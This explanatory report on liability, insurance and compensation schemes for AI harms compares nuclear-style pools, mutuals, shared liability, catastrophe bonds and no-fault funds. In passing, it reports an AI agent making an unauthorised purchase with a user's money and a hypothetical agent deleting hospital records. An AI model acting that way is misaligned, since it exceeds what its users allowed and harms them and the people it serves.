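Two other rules simplify claims. After a serious enough accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, including the defence that they were not at fault. The operator's insurance also covers anyone else who may be liable. If a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the operator's insurance would still pay the victims, who would not need to work out which company to pursue.

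### Applying the nuclear model to AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) would apply similar rules to frontier developers, but only for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or what was harmed, such as a power grid or a water system. The accident with the patient records would almost certainly not qualify, so the hospital's patients would have to rely on ordinary law.

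For qualifying events, the developer would be liable without proof of carelessness, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. The developer would have to insure this liability, and the law would cap it.

Trout wants insurance to be mandatory partly because developers may be unable to pay the damages a court awards against them. The most successful developers may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because they moved fastest, and a premium makes them pay something for that danger now. Finally, if insurance were voluntary, the riskiest companies might be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone.

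The cap benefits developers in one sense. Trout defends it by arguing that every company's liability is already limited, since a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it owns. If the law sets the cap well above that point and insurance covers the gap, victims can collect more than they could under unlimited liability. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it might just lead them to do less.

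The rule that only the developer is liable is harder to defend. Suppose a power company ignored the developer's warnings and gave an AI agent unrestricted access to its grid controls, and the agent caused a blackout. Under this rule, the power company would owe the victims nothing. Trout answers that users become less able to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous and as developers come to know much more about them than their customers do. That may be true of most users, but the power company could have prevented the blackout by restricting the agent's access.

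There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers each owed $166 million, the second layer would hold only $830 million. Reaching $200 billion would require about $40 billion from each, which might bankrupt some of the companies meant to compensate the victims.

### One insurer for the whole industry

By 2025, Trout had become more specific about who should provide the insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares two ways to write a law requiring developers to carry insurance.

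In the version he rejects, many developers and users of AI must insure against a wide range of harms, with coverage limits of around $100 million. Several insurers would compete to sell these policies, and most would wait for claims to come in before studying the risk closely. They would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest technology companies would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies that they own and that are unlikely to tell them to slow down.

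His preferred version applies only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Policies could not exclude events that insurers usually refuse to cover, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating and could not be a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

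No such policy exists today. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few of them might cover a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. He expects premiums to be high but thinks the largest developers could afford them.

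Trout would fill the gap by encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so premiums should be lower. Engineers from the member companies could also help it assess risk. If developers refused to form one, the government could compel insurance companies to provide cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout thinks even the threat of this would be useful.

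*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani co-founded the company that Trout works for, so both have a commercial interest in a market for AI insurance. Trout says the company did not fund his research.

Any of these insurers would have to price events that have never happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Trout suggests a similar duty to look for new threats. He thinks insurers price known dangers reasonably well but suffer ruinous losses from dangers nobody had considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

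### Making rivals pay for what one developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that developers share losses by law, rather than by joining a mutual insurance company. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the others would have to pay the rest.

The idea resembles the second layer of the nuclear regime, except in how it sets each company's share. Under Price-Anderson, every operator owes the same maximum per reactor, however well it runs the plant. Friedman would set each developer's share by its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion and can pay only $40 billion. Three rivals with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would then owe $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion of the remaining $60 billion.

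Friedman hopes developers would then watch each other. A company that might owe $30 billion for a rival's mistake has a reason to share its safety tools and insist on outside audits. He would also exempt agreements on these measures from competition law.

The formula may measure the wrong thing. Computing power and revenue are easy to check, but they indicate how much AI a company produces and reveal little about how carefully it works. A cautious company with a large model might owe more than a reckless company with a smaller one.

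Developers might also become careless because their rivals will cover part of the damage. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the others pay only after the developer at fault has spent everything it can. He worries that this could bankrupt a company that was close to an important safety discovery, and that a less scrupulous competitor might buy what was left of it. One alternative is for the others to pay above a fixed sum and for the developer at fault to repay them over time.

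None of this changes who is liable in the first place. Friedman acknowledges that if victims rarely win against the developer that caused the harm, its rivals have little to fear. His plan would work best alongside a rule such as strict liability, and Weil also supports it for losses that insurers cannot cover.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise the money from investors. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil suggest catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes.

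A developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors would buy it, and that company would keep their money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors an annual return, called a coupon. Investors would get their money back when the bond ended unless a catastrophe occurred first, in which case some or all of it would go towards paying for the damage. Victims could receive that money even if the developer were insolvent, because it would already be set aside.

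The coupon depends on how much investors expect to lose. The essay assumes an average loss of 2 per cent of the fund each year, and that investors demand an extra return of four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. The coupon is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. That is $70 million to $100 million per developer, far less than the $2 billion Trout wants. The essay calls this a starting point and suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

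A bond needs a precise rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources exceeding a set amount, is faster, but somebody has to decide in advance which events indicate a catastrophe. A third rule would release the money when industry-wide losses from AI passed a set figure. This avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but weakens each company's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining rules, so that a technical failure would move the money into a protected account and a court ruling would release it.

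The coupon would depend on an independent safety score, to reward safer developers. If nobody bought the bonds, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors disliked the timing of the losses, since a serious AI accident would probably also cause AI companies' shares to fall, and many investors would lose money on the bonds and the shares at once.

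### A government insurer with a fee for each training run

A disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which Weil says cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, would exhaust every fund described so far. Trout's other 2024 proposal would have the government insure developers against losses that private insurers cannot cover.

His AI Disaster Insurance Program would be compulsory for any developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its methods. The developer would pay a fee before each training run, and unlike the old nuclear fee, it would depend on how dangerous the run was. If a government agency estimated that a disaster would cost $500 billion, and experts put the chance of a training run causing it at one in 10,000, the fee for that disaster would be $50 million.

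The experts would include the developers' own staff, who may know the most about the danger but also have a reason to play it down. Trout proposes a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 per cent choose "one in 10,000" but the average prediction was 15 per cent, everyone who chose it gets the bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so each expert should expect to score best by answering honestly, provided that most of the others are honest too.

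That may not be enough for a developer with $50 million at stake. Trout's strongest safeguard is to leave out a developer's own answers when the agency calculates that developer's fee. The developer then gains nothing by playing down the danger, but it might exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would fine anyone who colluded. The method has done well in the studies he cites, but he accepts that it needs more testing.

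Some of the fees would fund safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

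Trout admits that neither a government nor a company could pay for human extinction. He treats the fee for that danger as a tax on risky training runs. It would not compensate anyone, but it would work if it made developers more careful or led them to train fewer dangerous models.

### Who pays last?

The table compares the designs. "Limit" means the most that the law or the fund would make available, where the design sets a figure.

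| Design | Who is liable, and for what | Limit | Who insures | Who pays above the insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2020 | Operators of high-risk AI, without proof of fault | €2 million for deaths and injuries | Private insurers | Nobody, unless another law applies |
| Weil | Developers, with punitive damages for near-catastrophes | None | Private insurers | The developer, then perhaps its rivals or the state |
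| Price-Anderson | Reactor operators, for nuclear accidents | About $16 billion | American Nuclear Insurers | All operators, then Congress if it chooses |
| Trout's nuclear model | Developers alone, for critical occurrences | A cap well above what a developer could pay | A pool of insurers or a mutual | The state |
| Trout's mutual | The few frontier developers, for specified catastrophes | At least $2 billion of insurance | The developers' own mutual | The developer, up to any legal cap |
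| Friedman | Whichever developer a court holds liable | None | Optional | The other developers |
| Catastrophe bonds | Whoever is liable under existing law | $350–500 million at first | Investors | The developer |
| Trout's government insurer | Developers alone, for uninsurable losses | Not fixed | The government | Nobody |

Only the first two designs would help the hospital's patients, and the first would help very little. The others are for disasters, where the main problem is finding enough money. Victims or taxpayers would still bear the losses above a certain point. The designs mostly change how high that point is and how much developers have to pay before losses reach it.

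### What the law requires now

By early December 2026, no jurisdiction was known to require frontier developers to insure against harm their models cause to other people. Tam's *United States* describes the duties that American states have created, none of which is a duty to buy insurance. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and Connecticut protects whistleblowers. On 18 November California also published wide-ranging recommendations for new laws, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Italy's new right to claim directly from a liability insurer helps claimants only if the company has a policy.

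Congress has passed none of the federal bills. Weil argues that an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could add compulsory insurance, since the bill already provides for licensed assessors and federal oversight. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, argued that AI developers should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the senators did not agree on what to do next.

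The Trump administration at first favoured liability over new rules. In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks preferred to rely on existing liability law. A month later, the White House's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose more about AI, according to Eastland (2026) in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. The two positions are compatible if the relief applies only to what companies disclose, but broader relief would weaken every proposal that depends on developer liability.

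*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, reports that some industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop, under which the government would pay for the largest losses. The head of one AI insurer told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

A backstop could follow either of two American precedents. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government shares the cost of extreme losses from terrorism, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, it promised to cover nuclear plant operators directly. Trout argues that the government would probably have to help after a disaster anyway, so it may as well charge developers in advance. Unless developers paid a charge that reflected the danger, a backstop would protect them as Trout's proposed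 government insurer would, but without the incentive meant to make them careful.

People also disagree about what the insurance is for. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. A backstop would help, because it should make policies cheaper and easier to buy. Weil is willing to let high premiums slow a developer down, and a generous backstop would remove some of that pressure.

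No bill or programme to create a backstop appears to have followed by early December. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised investigations of AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what any legislation would look like.

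## Which proposals would compensate victims without a lawsuit?

Liability insurance pays only when a victim has a valid legal claim. The man with the penicillin allergy might still need a lawyer, an expert witness and several years, even if the developer carried all the insurance that Weil would require. No-fault schemes would spare him this. They come closest to what Ewald described, because they pay without finding anyone at fault. They differ most in who ultimately pays, which could be the developer, its industry, the taxpayer or an insurer.

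### Why victims might prefer a fund

In February 2025 Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, a loss that nobody would take to court. OpenAI had installed safeguards against such purchases, but they failed. Haykel takes this as a sign that agents may do harm even when their designers were not grossly negligent.

Larger losses justify a lawsuit, but the victim has to show what went wrong inside a system that even its makers may not fully understand. Haykel writes that under a no-fault scheme, the administrators need only check that the harm happened and falls into a covered category, such as unauthorised payments. Victims would know roughly when to expect their money, and developers could budget for the cost.

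Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, add a legal difficulty that better evidence would not remove. In the legal systems they compare, defendants are generally not liable, under either negligence or strict liability, for a type of harm they could not have foreseen. Some machine-learning systems behave in ways that nobody could have foreseen, so a victim might know exactly what happened and still lose. The paper cites Tracy Pearl, a legal scholar who studied self-driving cars, for the view that American courts may need several decades to settle such questions.

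This argument is strongest when a system fails in a new way. It would not help the developer of the hospital's agent, because the developer had seen similar deletions in a test.

### Logue's federal statute for physical injuries

Kyle Logue, an American law professor, wants Congress to replace lawsuits over physical injuries arising from the use of AI. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), he proposes that the companies that make and deploy AI systems pay for all such injuries, regardless of fault, including those from self-driving cars, medical AI and robots. Product liability is narrower because the victim has to prove a defect.

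The statute would follow the model of workers' compensation. An injured person would apply to an administrative body instead of a court. If the injury qualified, the body would award benefits from a fixed schedule for financial losses and for losses such as pain. In return, the victim could not bring a claim under state law for any harm the statute covered.

If the statute covered the hospital's agent, all the patients could apply without having to prove that the developer ignored a warning. The hospital could not recover its $3 million this way, because rebuilding a database is not a physical injury. The ban on state claims would also probably prevent courts from awarding Weil's punitive damages for the injuries that Logue's statute covered, because those damages depend on ordinary lawsuits.

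Logue thinks a scheme like this is right only under three conditions:

1. **The company can prevent the harm most cheaply.** It must also be a company that will respond to the cost. A developer can repair a fault once for every user, whereas each hospital would have to guard against it separately.
2. **Consumers will not prevent it.** People misjudge risks, and their own insurance does not correct them. A health insurer charges a customer the same premium whether she rides in the safest robotaxi in town or the most dangerous one, so she has no financial reason to pay extra for the safer ride. Logue calls this the first-party insurance externality.
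3. **The remaining risk is insurable.** Even careful companies will injure some people. If those injuries happen independently of each other, a company can insure against them and add the cost to its price.

Financial and legal AI fails the third condition. If an AI adviser puts its customers' savings into shares and the market falls by 30 per cent, the customers all lose money at once, and a scheme that repaid them would make the developer insure the stock market. For this kind of AI, Logue would keep lawsuits and have developers owe customers a heightened standard of care and a duty of loyalty, meaning that the adviser must put the customer's interests first. Developers would also be strictly liable when the AI failed to carry out an instruction. A developer would pay if its agent bought 10,000 shares when the customer had asked for 1,000, but not just because the shares later fell.

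Physical injuries can be correlated too, for example if a bad software update reaches every self-driving car of one make. By Logue's own reasoning, that part of the risk would need some other arrangement.

Such schemes could also put machines at a disadvantage when they compete with people. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin earlier proposed a similar scheme for highly automated vehicles, and a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that it could make those vehicles more expensive even though they should be safer than human drivers. A proposal published by the Cato Institute would avoid this by making carmakers pay for accidents in all cars, including those that people drive. There is no similarly easy remedy in medicine. If a hospital pays for every injury that an AI system causes but only for the negligent mistakes of its doctors, it may prefer the doctors even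 where they make more mistakes.

*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* also criticizes the cost, pointing out that many victims already have health insurance, so the company's liability insurance would often cover the same injury a second time and customers would pay for both through higher prices. Based on Logue's second condition, one could reply that the duplicate cover gives the company a reason to prevent injuries, while the health insurer's flat premium does not. Whether that justifies the extra cost depends on how many injuries companies would prevent.

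In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie (2025) objects that proposals of this kind for medical AI stretch the principles of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, too far. The objection is weak against a statute, because Congress can create a scheme outside tort law, as American states did for workplace accidents. It is stronger against Logue's fallback idea that courts could move gradually towards the same result without legislation.

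### Tran's fund and the vaccine programmes

Vaccines protect many people but injure a few, and several countries compensate the injured without determining who was at fault. The American programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to Haykel. A tax on each dose funds it, and people who believe a covered vaccine injured them generally must apply to it before they can sue the manufacturer.

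In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025), Ha-Chi Tran proposes adapting this idea to AI, but only for harm that occurs in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator supervises a company's test of a new product in real conditions and suspends some of the usual rules. The state would compensate people harmed in such tests, and they would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

Tran's main reason is that the state helps create the risk by designing and supervising the sandbox. The suspended rules may also be the ones a victim would have relied on in court. If a regulator lets a company test a diagnostic system without the usual human check, a patient will find it harder to argue that the company was careless to omit it. Tran also worries that small companies in poorer countries may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and hopes that a dependable fund would make the public more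 willing to accept the tests.

These are good reasons for public money inside a sandbox, but they do not apply to an ordinary commercial release. No regulator designed the hospital's purchase of its agent or relaxed any rules for it. The fund would therefore not cover most harm from frontier developers' models, and those developers are much better able to pay than the small firms Tran has in mind.

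Tran suggests that the fund could operate alongside strict liability, but leaves open whether victims would keep the right to sue and how government and industry would divide the costs. The proposal also has no rule for recovering money from a developer that ran its test badly. This matters more than it would for vaccines, because the vaccine tax adds to the price of the product that causes the injuries, whereas general taxation would charge people who had nothing to do with the test.

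### A guarantee fund that the industry pays for

When a bank fails, a deposit guarantee scheme repays its savers, usually with money that other banks have contributed. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would set up similar funds for AI, one for each sector, under the agency that already regulates it. Each fund would compensate people who could not win in court because the harm was unforeseeable. It would also accept claims that were too complex or expensive to litigate.

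Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a scheme that AI companies would have to join and contribute to in advance, with riskier companies paying more. Taxpayers and people who use AI would pay nothing, because the scheme is meant to affect the companies' behaviour.

A victim would apply to the fund and receive an offer, then either accept it and give up the right to sue, or refuse it and go to court. Suppose the fund offers $100,000, a successful lawsuit would win $250,000, and suing costs $20,000 whether the victim wins or loses. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, the lawsuit is worth $55,000 on average, and most people would take the offer. With a 60 per cent chance it is worth $130,000, and some would sue. The strongest cases, including those where a developer had ignored its own test results, would therefore be the most likely to reach a judge. But a victim who cannot work and needs money for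 bills may accept the offer even when the case is strong. Logue's statute would keep both strong and weak cases out of court.

The compensation process comes from Pearl's proposal for a fund for victims of self-driving car crashes in the United States. Buyers and sellers of the cars would both pay a tax on each sale. The federal road safety agency would run the fund, which would compensate deaths and injuries in full. Manufacturers could choose whether to take part, but those that did would have to share data and join programmes to improve their designs. Participating manufacturers would therefore have to disclose some information about their accidents even if no victim sued.

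Erdélyi and Erdélyi also want to change negligence law for cases in which the harm *was* foreseeable, and this second proposal is more favourable to developers. American lawyers sometimes describe negligence with the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. If *P* is the probability of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the cost of preventing it, a company is negligent when it fails to take a precaution for which

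*P* × *L* > *B*.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social benefit of the AI, *U*, so that the company is negligent only if

*P* × *L* > *B* + *U*.

Suppose repairing the deletion fault would have cost the hospital's developer $200,000, and without the repair there was a 5 per cent chance of a $12 million accident. The expected loss is $600,000, so the developer was negligent under the usual formula. If a court valued the agent's social benefit at $500,000 and added it to the cost of the repair, the total would be $700,000 and the developer would win. That seems wrong, because the repaired agent would have been just as useful. The benefit should count only to the extent that the precaution would reduce it, and a court can already treat that reduction as part of the precaution's cost.

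### The British rule: the insurer pays first

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires insurers to compensate victims before anyone determines who was at fault. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. People insured under the policy can also claim for their own injuries.

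Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist whose losses come to £200,000, and a court finds that she was 25 per cent to blame for riding without lights. The car's insurer owes her £150,000. If a software fault makes the developer legally liable to the cyclist, the developer owes the insurer the same £150,000. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the loss and recovers it over time through premiums. The cyclist keeps her right to sue the developer directly, although she has little reason to use it.

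If the accident happened because the owner had ignored a safety-critical software update, the insurer would still pay the cyclist, but could recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allowed. The policy could also exclude a claim for the owner's own injuries.

The insurer's right to recover does not make the developer liable for anything new. The insurer has to prove a case under ordinary law and faces all the difficulties the cyclist avoided, although it may have seen the same fault in fifty other claims. It also needs the vehicle's data. The government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires driverless pilots to record safety data and carry insurance that covers the 2018 liability. But Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists insurers' access to data among the questions that further regulations must still settle.

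The central provision, *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, has been in force since 21 April 2021. It applies only to vehicles that the Secretary of State has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The government guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) says that a new authorisation scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 should replace the list in the second half of 2027. The law firm CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that insurers will continue to meet other road users' claims under the 2018 Act.

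Nobody yet knows how well the rule works, because Britain has apparently had no vehicles to apply it to in the more than five years the rule has existed. Uber and the British AI company Wayve began offering robotaxi rides in London on 3 September 2026, but each car has a licensed safety driver. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if no person is controlling it or needs to monitor it, so the insurer's automatic liability probably does not apply to these cars, according to *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) by the London law firm Anthony Gold. A cyclist hit by one might therefore have to prove negligence or a defect. Britain opened a permit route for driverless services in May, but Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that it remained unused. In late October, Anthony Gold wrote that fully autonomous vehicles were still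 not available on British roads.

The same arrangement could work for other AI systems if their users had to carry insurance. The hospital's insurer would pay the patients their $12 million, then use the developer's test logs as evidence in court or to negotiate a settlement.

| Scheme | Who pays the victim? | Which harms? | Can the victim still sue? | Can the payer recover from the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
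| Logue | Makers and deployers of the AI | Physical injuries from its use | Not under state law | The developer already pays as a maker |
| Tran | The state, perhaps with industry | Harm from tests in regulatory sandboxes | Undecided | No rule proposed |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies, through a fund | Unforeseeable harm, and claims too costly or complex for court | Yes, until they accept an award | No rule proposed |
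| British rule | The vehicle's insurer | Injuries and most property damage by a self-driving vehicle | Yes | Yes, if the developer is legally liable |

### Do these schemes spare the developer?

Haykel warns that a collective fund could create moral hazard and lead developers to spend too little on safety research. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge the same problem in existing no-fault insurance, which they say promotes carelessness.

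Logue responds that his statute would charge companies more than negligence law does, because they would pay for every covered injury, not only those where a victim can prove carelessness. Companies would therefore save money by making any improvement that cost less than the injuries it prevented, including improvements that no court would have thought to require. This argument is convincing if the benefits match the victims' losses. If the benefits are much lower, as they were in France after 1898, companies again pay for only part of the harm.

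Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* argues more broadly for such schemes, claiming that workers' compensation promotes safety better than lawsuits did at the time or would now. The French asbestos cases give reason to doubt this for harms that take decades to appear.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi rely on the contributions to give developers a reason to prevent accidents. A developer that paid a flat fee of $10 million a year would save nothing by halving its accidents, but it might save $5 million if the fee depended on its risk. They suggest estimating the fees partly from what victims could win in court, which is an awkward basis for a fund meant largely for claims that courts would reject. Haykel says that the data needed to set any such fees hardly exist, and suggests that the government collect reports of AI failures and try out funds in narrow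 areas first, such as AI agents that make payments.

Tran's proposed fund would do the least to deter carelessness, because it would not make carelessness more expensive for companies. Tran considers the burden on companies part of the problem, since strict liability might discourage them from testing useful products. A regulator could still stop a dangerous test.

A right of recourse most directly addresses the concern that insurance displaces responsibility, because whoever compensates the victim can recover the money from the company at fault. Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that this brings back the legal inquiry that no-fault insurance was supposed to avoid, with the same delay and expense. Under the British rule, the inquiry still costs money, but the victim does not have to wait for it. One of Haykel's models, the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, works similarly. It compensates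 victims when the polluter cannot or will not pay, then seeks to recover the money from the polluter. His other model is no-fault car insurance, used in twelve American states, which covers ordinary injuries without a lawsuit but lets people with severe injuries sue.

Letting a fund recover its payouts from the company responsible preserves that company's incentive to take care only if the fund does so, and FIVA, the French asbestos fund, apparently seldom did. A private insurer has a stronger motive to pursue the money because it keeps what it recovers. But few companies sell AI insurance, and if the same one covers both the hospital and the developer, it would be claiming against itself.

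## Does insurance weaken the incentive to prevent harm?

Haykel fears that a compensation fund would make developers careless. Landes (2013), in *The Normative Foundations of (Social) Insurance*, notes that people have used the same argument against insurance for fire, illness and unemployment. Economists usually answer that the effect depends on how the premium is set. Insurance gives a company less reason to be careful if it pays the same amount however it behaves, but the incentive can survive if the premium falls as the company becomes safer. Insurance can even strengthen the incentive for a company too poor to pay for the harm it might cause.

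### How much should a developer spend on safety?

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, sets out the basic model. Let *x* be what a company spends on preventing an accident, *p*(*x*) the probability of the accident at that level of spending, and *L* the loss it would cause. The best level of spending is the one that gives the lowest value of

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

The second term is the expected loss, so a 2 per cent chance of losing $100 billion counts as $2 billion.

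Suppose a frontier developer runs an agent that could cause a $100 billion disaster, and the developer can choose between three safety budgets for the year.

| Safety spending | Chance of a disaster | Expected loss | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $0.5 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $1.2 billion | 0.2% | $0.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

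Society does best if the developer spends $1.2 billion. The last $0.7 billion reduces the expected loss by $0.8 billion, so it is barely worth spending. Even if another $0.5 billion would remove the remaining danger, by this measure the developer should not spend it, because it would reduce the expected loss by only $0.2 billion. Many people would hesitate to agree when lives are at stake. Shavell accepts that fairness matters to people, especially after accidents, but usually leaves it out of the calculation for convenience. The model therefore describes the incentive to take care and does not address blame.

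If the developer were not liable for the disaster, it would spend nothing on safety, because an accident would cost it nothing. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay the whole $100 billion would face the same costs as society, so it would spend $1.2 billion on safety.

### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose the developer has $60 billion and no insurance. It is judgment-proof for this disaster, because it cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might then spend too little on running it safely.

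If the developer spends nothing on prevention now, its expected cost is $1.2 billion, which is 2 per cent of $60 billion. Spending $0.5 billion lowers its total expected cost, including the spending, to $1.1 billion, while spending $1.2 billion raises it to $1.32 billion. The developer therefore spends $0.5 billion, which leaves a disaster five times as likely as it should be.

The developer would spend nothing on safety if it had less than $50 billion, and it would choose the best safety budget only if it had more than $87.5 billion. Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, companies below a certain, very low level of assets take no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

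Negligence law can give a developer more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose a developer has $75 billion and a court would regard $1.2 billion as reasonable spending on care. If the developer spends that much, it has no liability. If it spends only $0.5 billion, its total expected cost, including liability, is $1.25 billion, so it chooses to spend the $1.2 billion. Under strict liability, the same developer would still have chosen $0.5 billion. But this advantage depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, and Haykel doubts that they do for AI agents.

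The model also leaves out the future profits that owners lose, along with their present assets, when a company goes bankrupt. Trout takes this point about bankruptcy from work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. If those profits were worth another $30 billion, the developer with $60 billion would behave as though it had $90 billion, and would choose the best budget. But concern for survival can also reduce safety, because a company that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident will save money on precautions. Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin profit margins.

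### What full insurance does to the choice

The next table gives the developer's own expected costs, in billions of dollars, for each safety budget. In the last two columns it has insurance for the whole $100 billion. The flat premium is $2 billion, which is what an insurer would have to charge if it expected the developer to take no precautions. (Administrative costs and profit are left aside.)

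| Safety spending | No insurance, $60 billion in assets | Full cover, flat premium | Full cover, premium based on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | **2.0** | 2.0 |
| $0.5 billion | **1.1** | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| $1.2 billion | 1.32 | 3.2 | **1.4** |

With a flat premium, the developer spends nothing on safety, because the insurer pays for any disaster and charges the same whatever precautions the developer takes. This moral hazard doubles the chance of a disaster, from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, although victims would collect $100 billion instead of $60 billion. Landes argues that moral hazard does not by itself make insurance a bad idea, since the benefits can outweigh it. That is plausible when the developer becomes only modestly less careful, but less so when better compensation comes with twice the chance of a disaster.

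If the insurer can see how much the developer spends and charges accordingly, the premium is $2 billion, $1 billion or $0.2 billion. The developer then chooses to spend $1.2 billion. Insurance corrects the mistake the developer would have made on its own.

The effect of insurance on prevention therefore depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell contrasts a safety device, which an insurer can check easily, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which is much harder to judge. Similarly, an insurer can confirm that an AI developer ran a test before releasing a model, but it will struggle to find out whether the staff took a worrying result seriously.

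An insurer that cannot observe how careful a customer is can use a deductible to leave the customer with part of the loss. This works poorly in the example. The developer would spend even $0.5 billion on safety only if its deductible exceeded $50 billion, and $1.2 billion only if it exceeded $87.5 billion, which is more than the developer has.

### Why insurance needs both liability and a mandate

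Given the choice, the developer with $60 billion would not buy the carefully priced policy, because its expected cost is $1.1 billion without insurance and $1.4 billion with it. The policy makes the developer pay for harm that it could not otherwise compensate and that victims would have borne. Shavell shows that a company that cares only about average results will never buy cover in this position, and that one that dislikes risk will buy it only if it has enough assets to protect.

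This is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make companies take more care when insurers can observe their precautions and less when they cannot. It may also keep small companies out of an activity they could have usefully carried on.

Requiring developers to buy insurance does not help if the law does not hold them liable. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report commissioned for California's policymakers, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the suggestion that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs of their products. Without liability, companies have no reason to buy the policies, as Lior noted. If the state forces them to, the premium will not reflect the danger to the public, because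 the insurer expects few claims.

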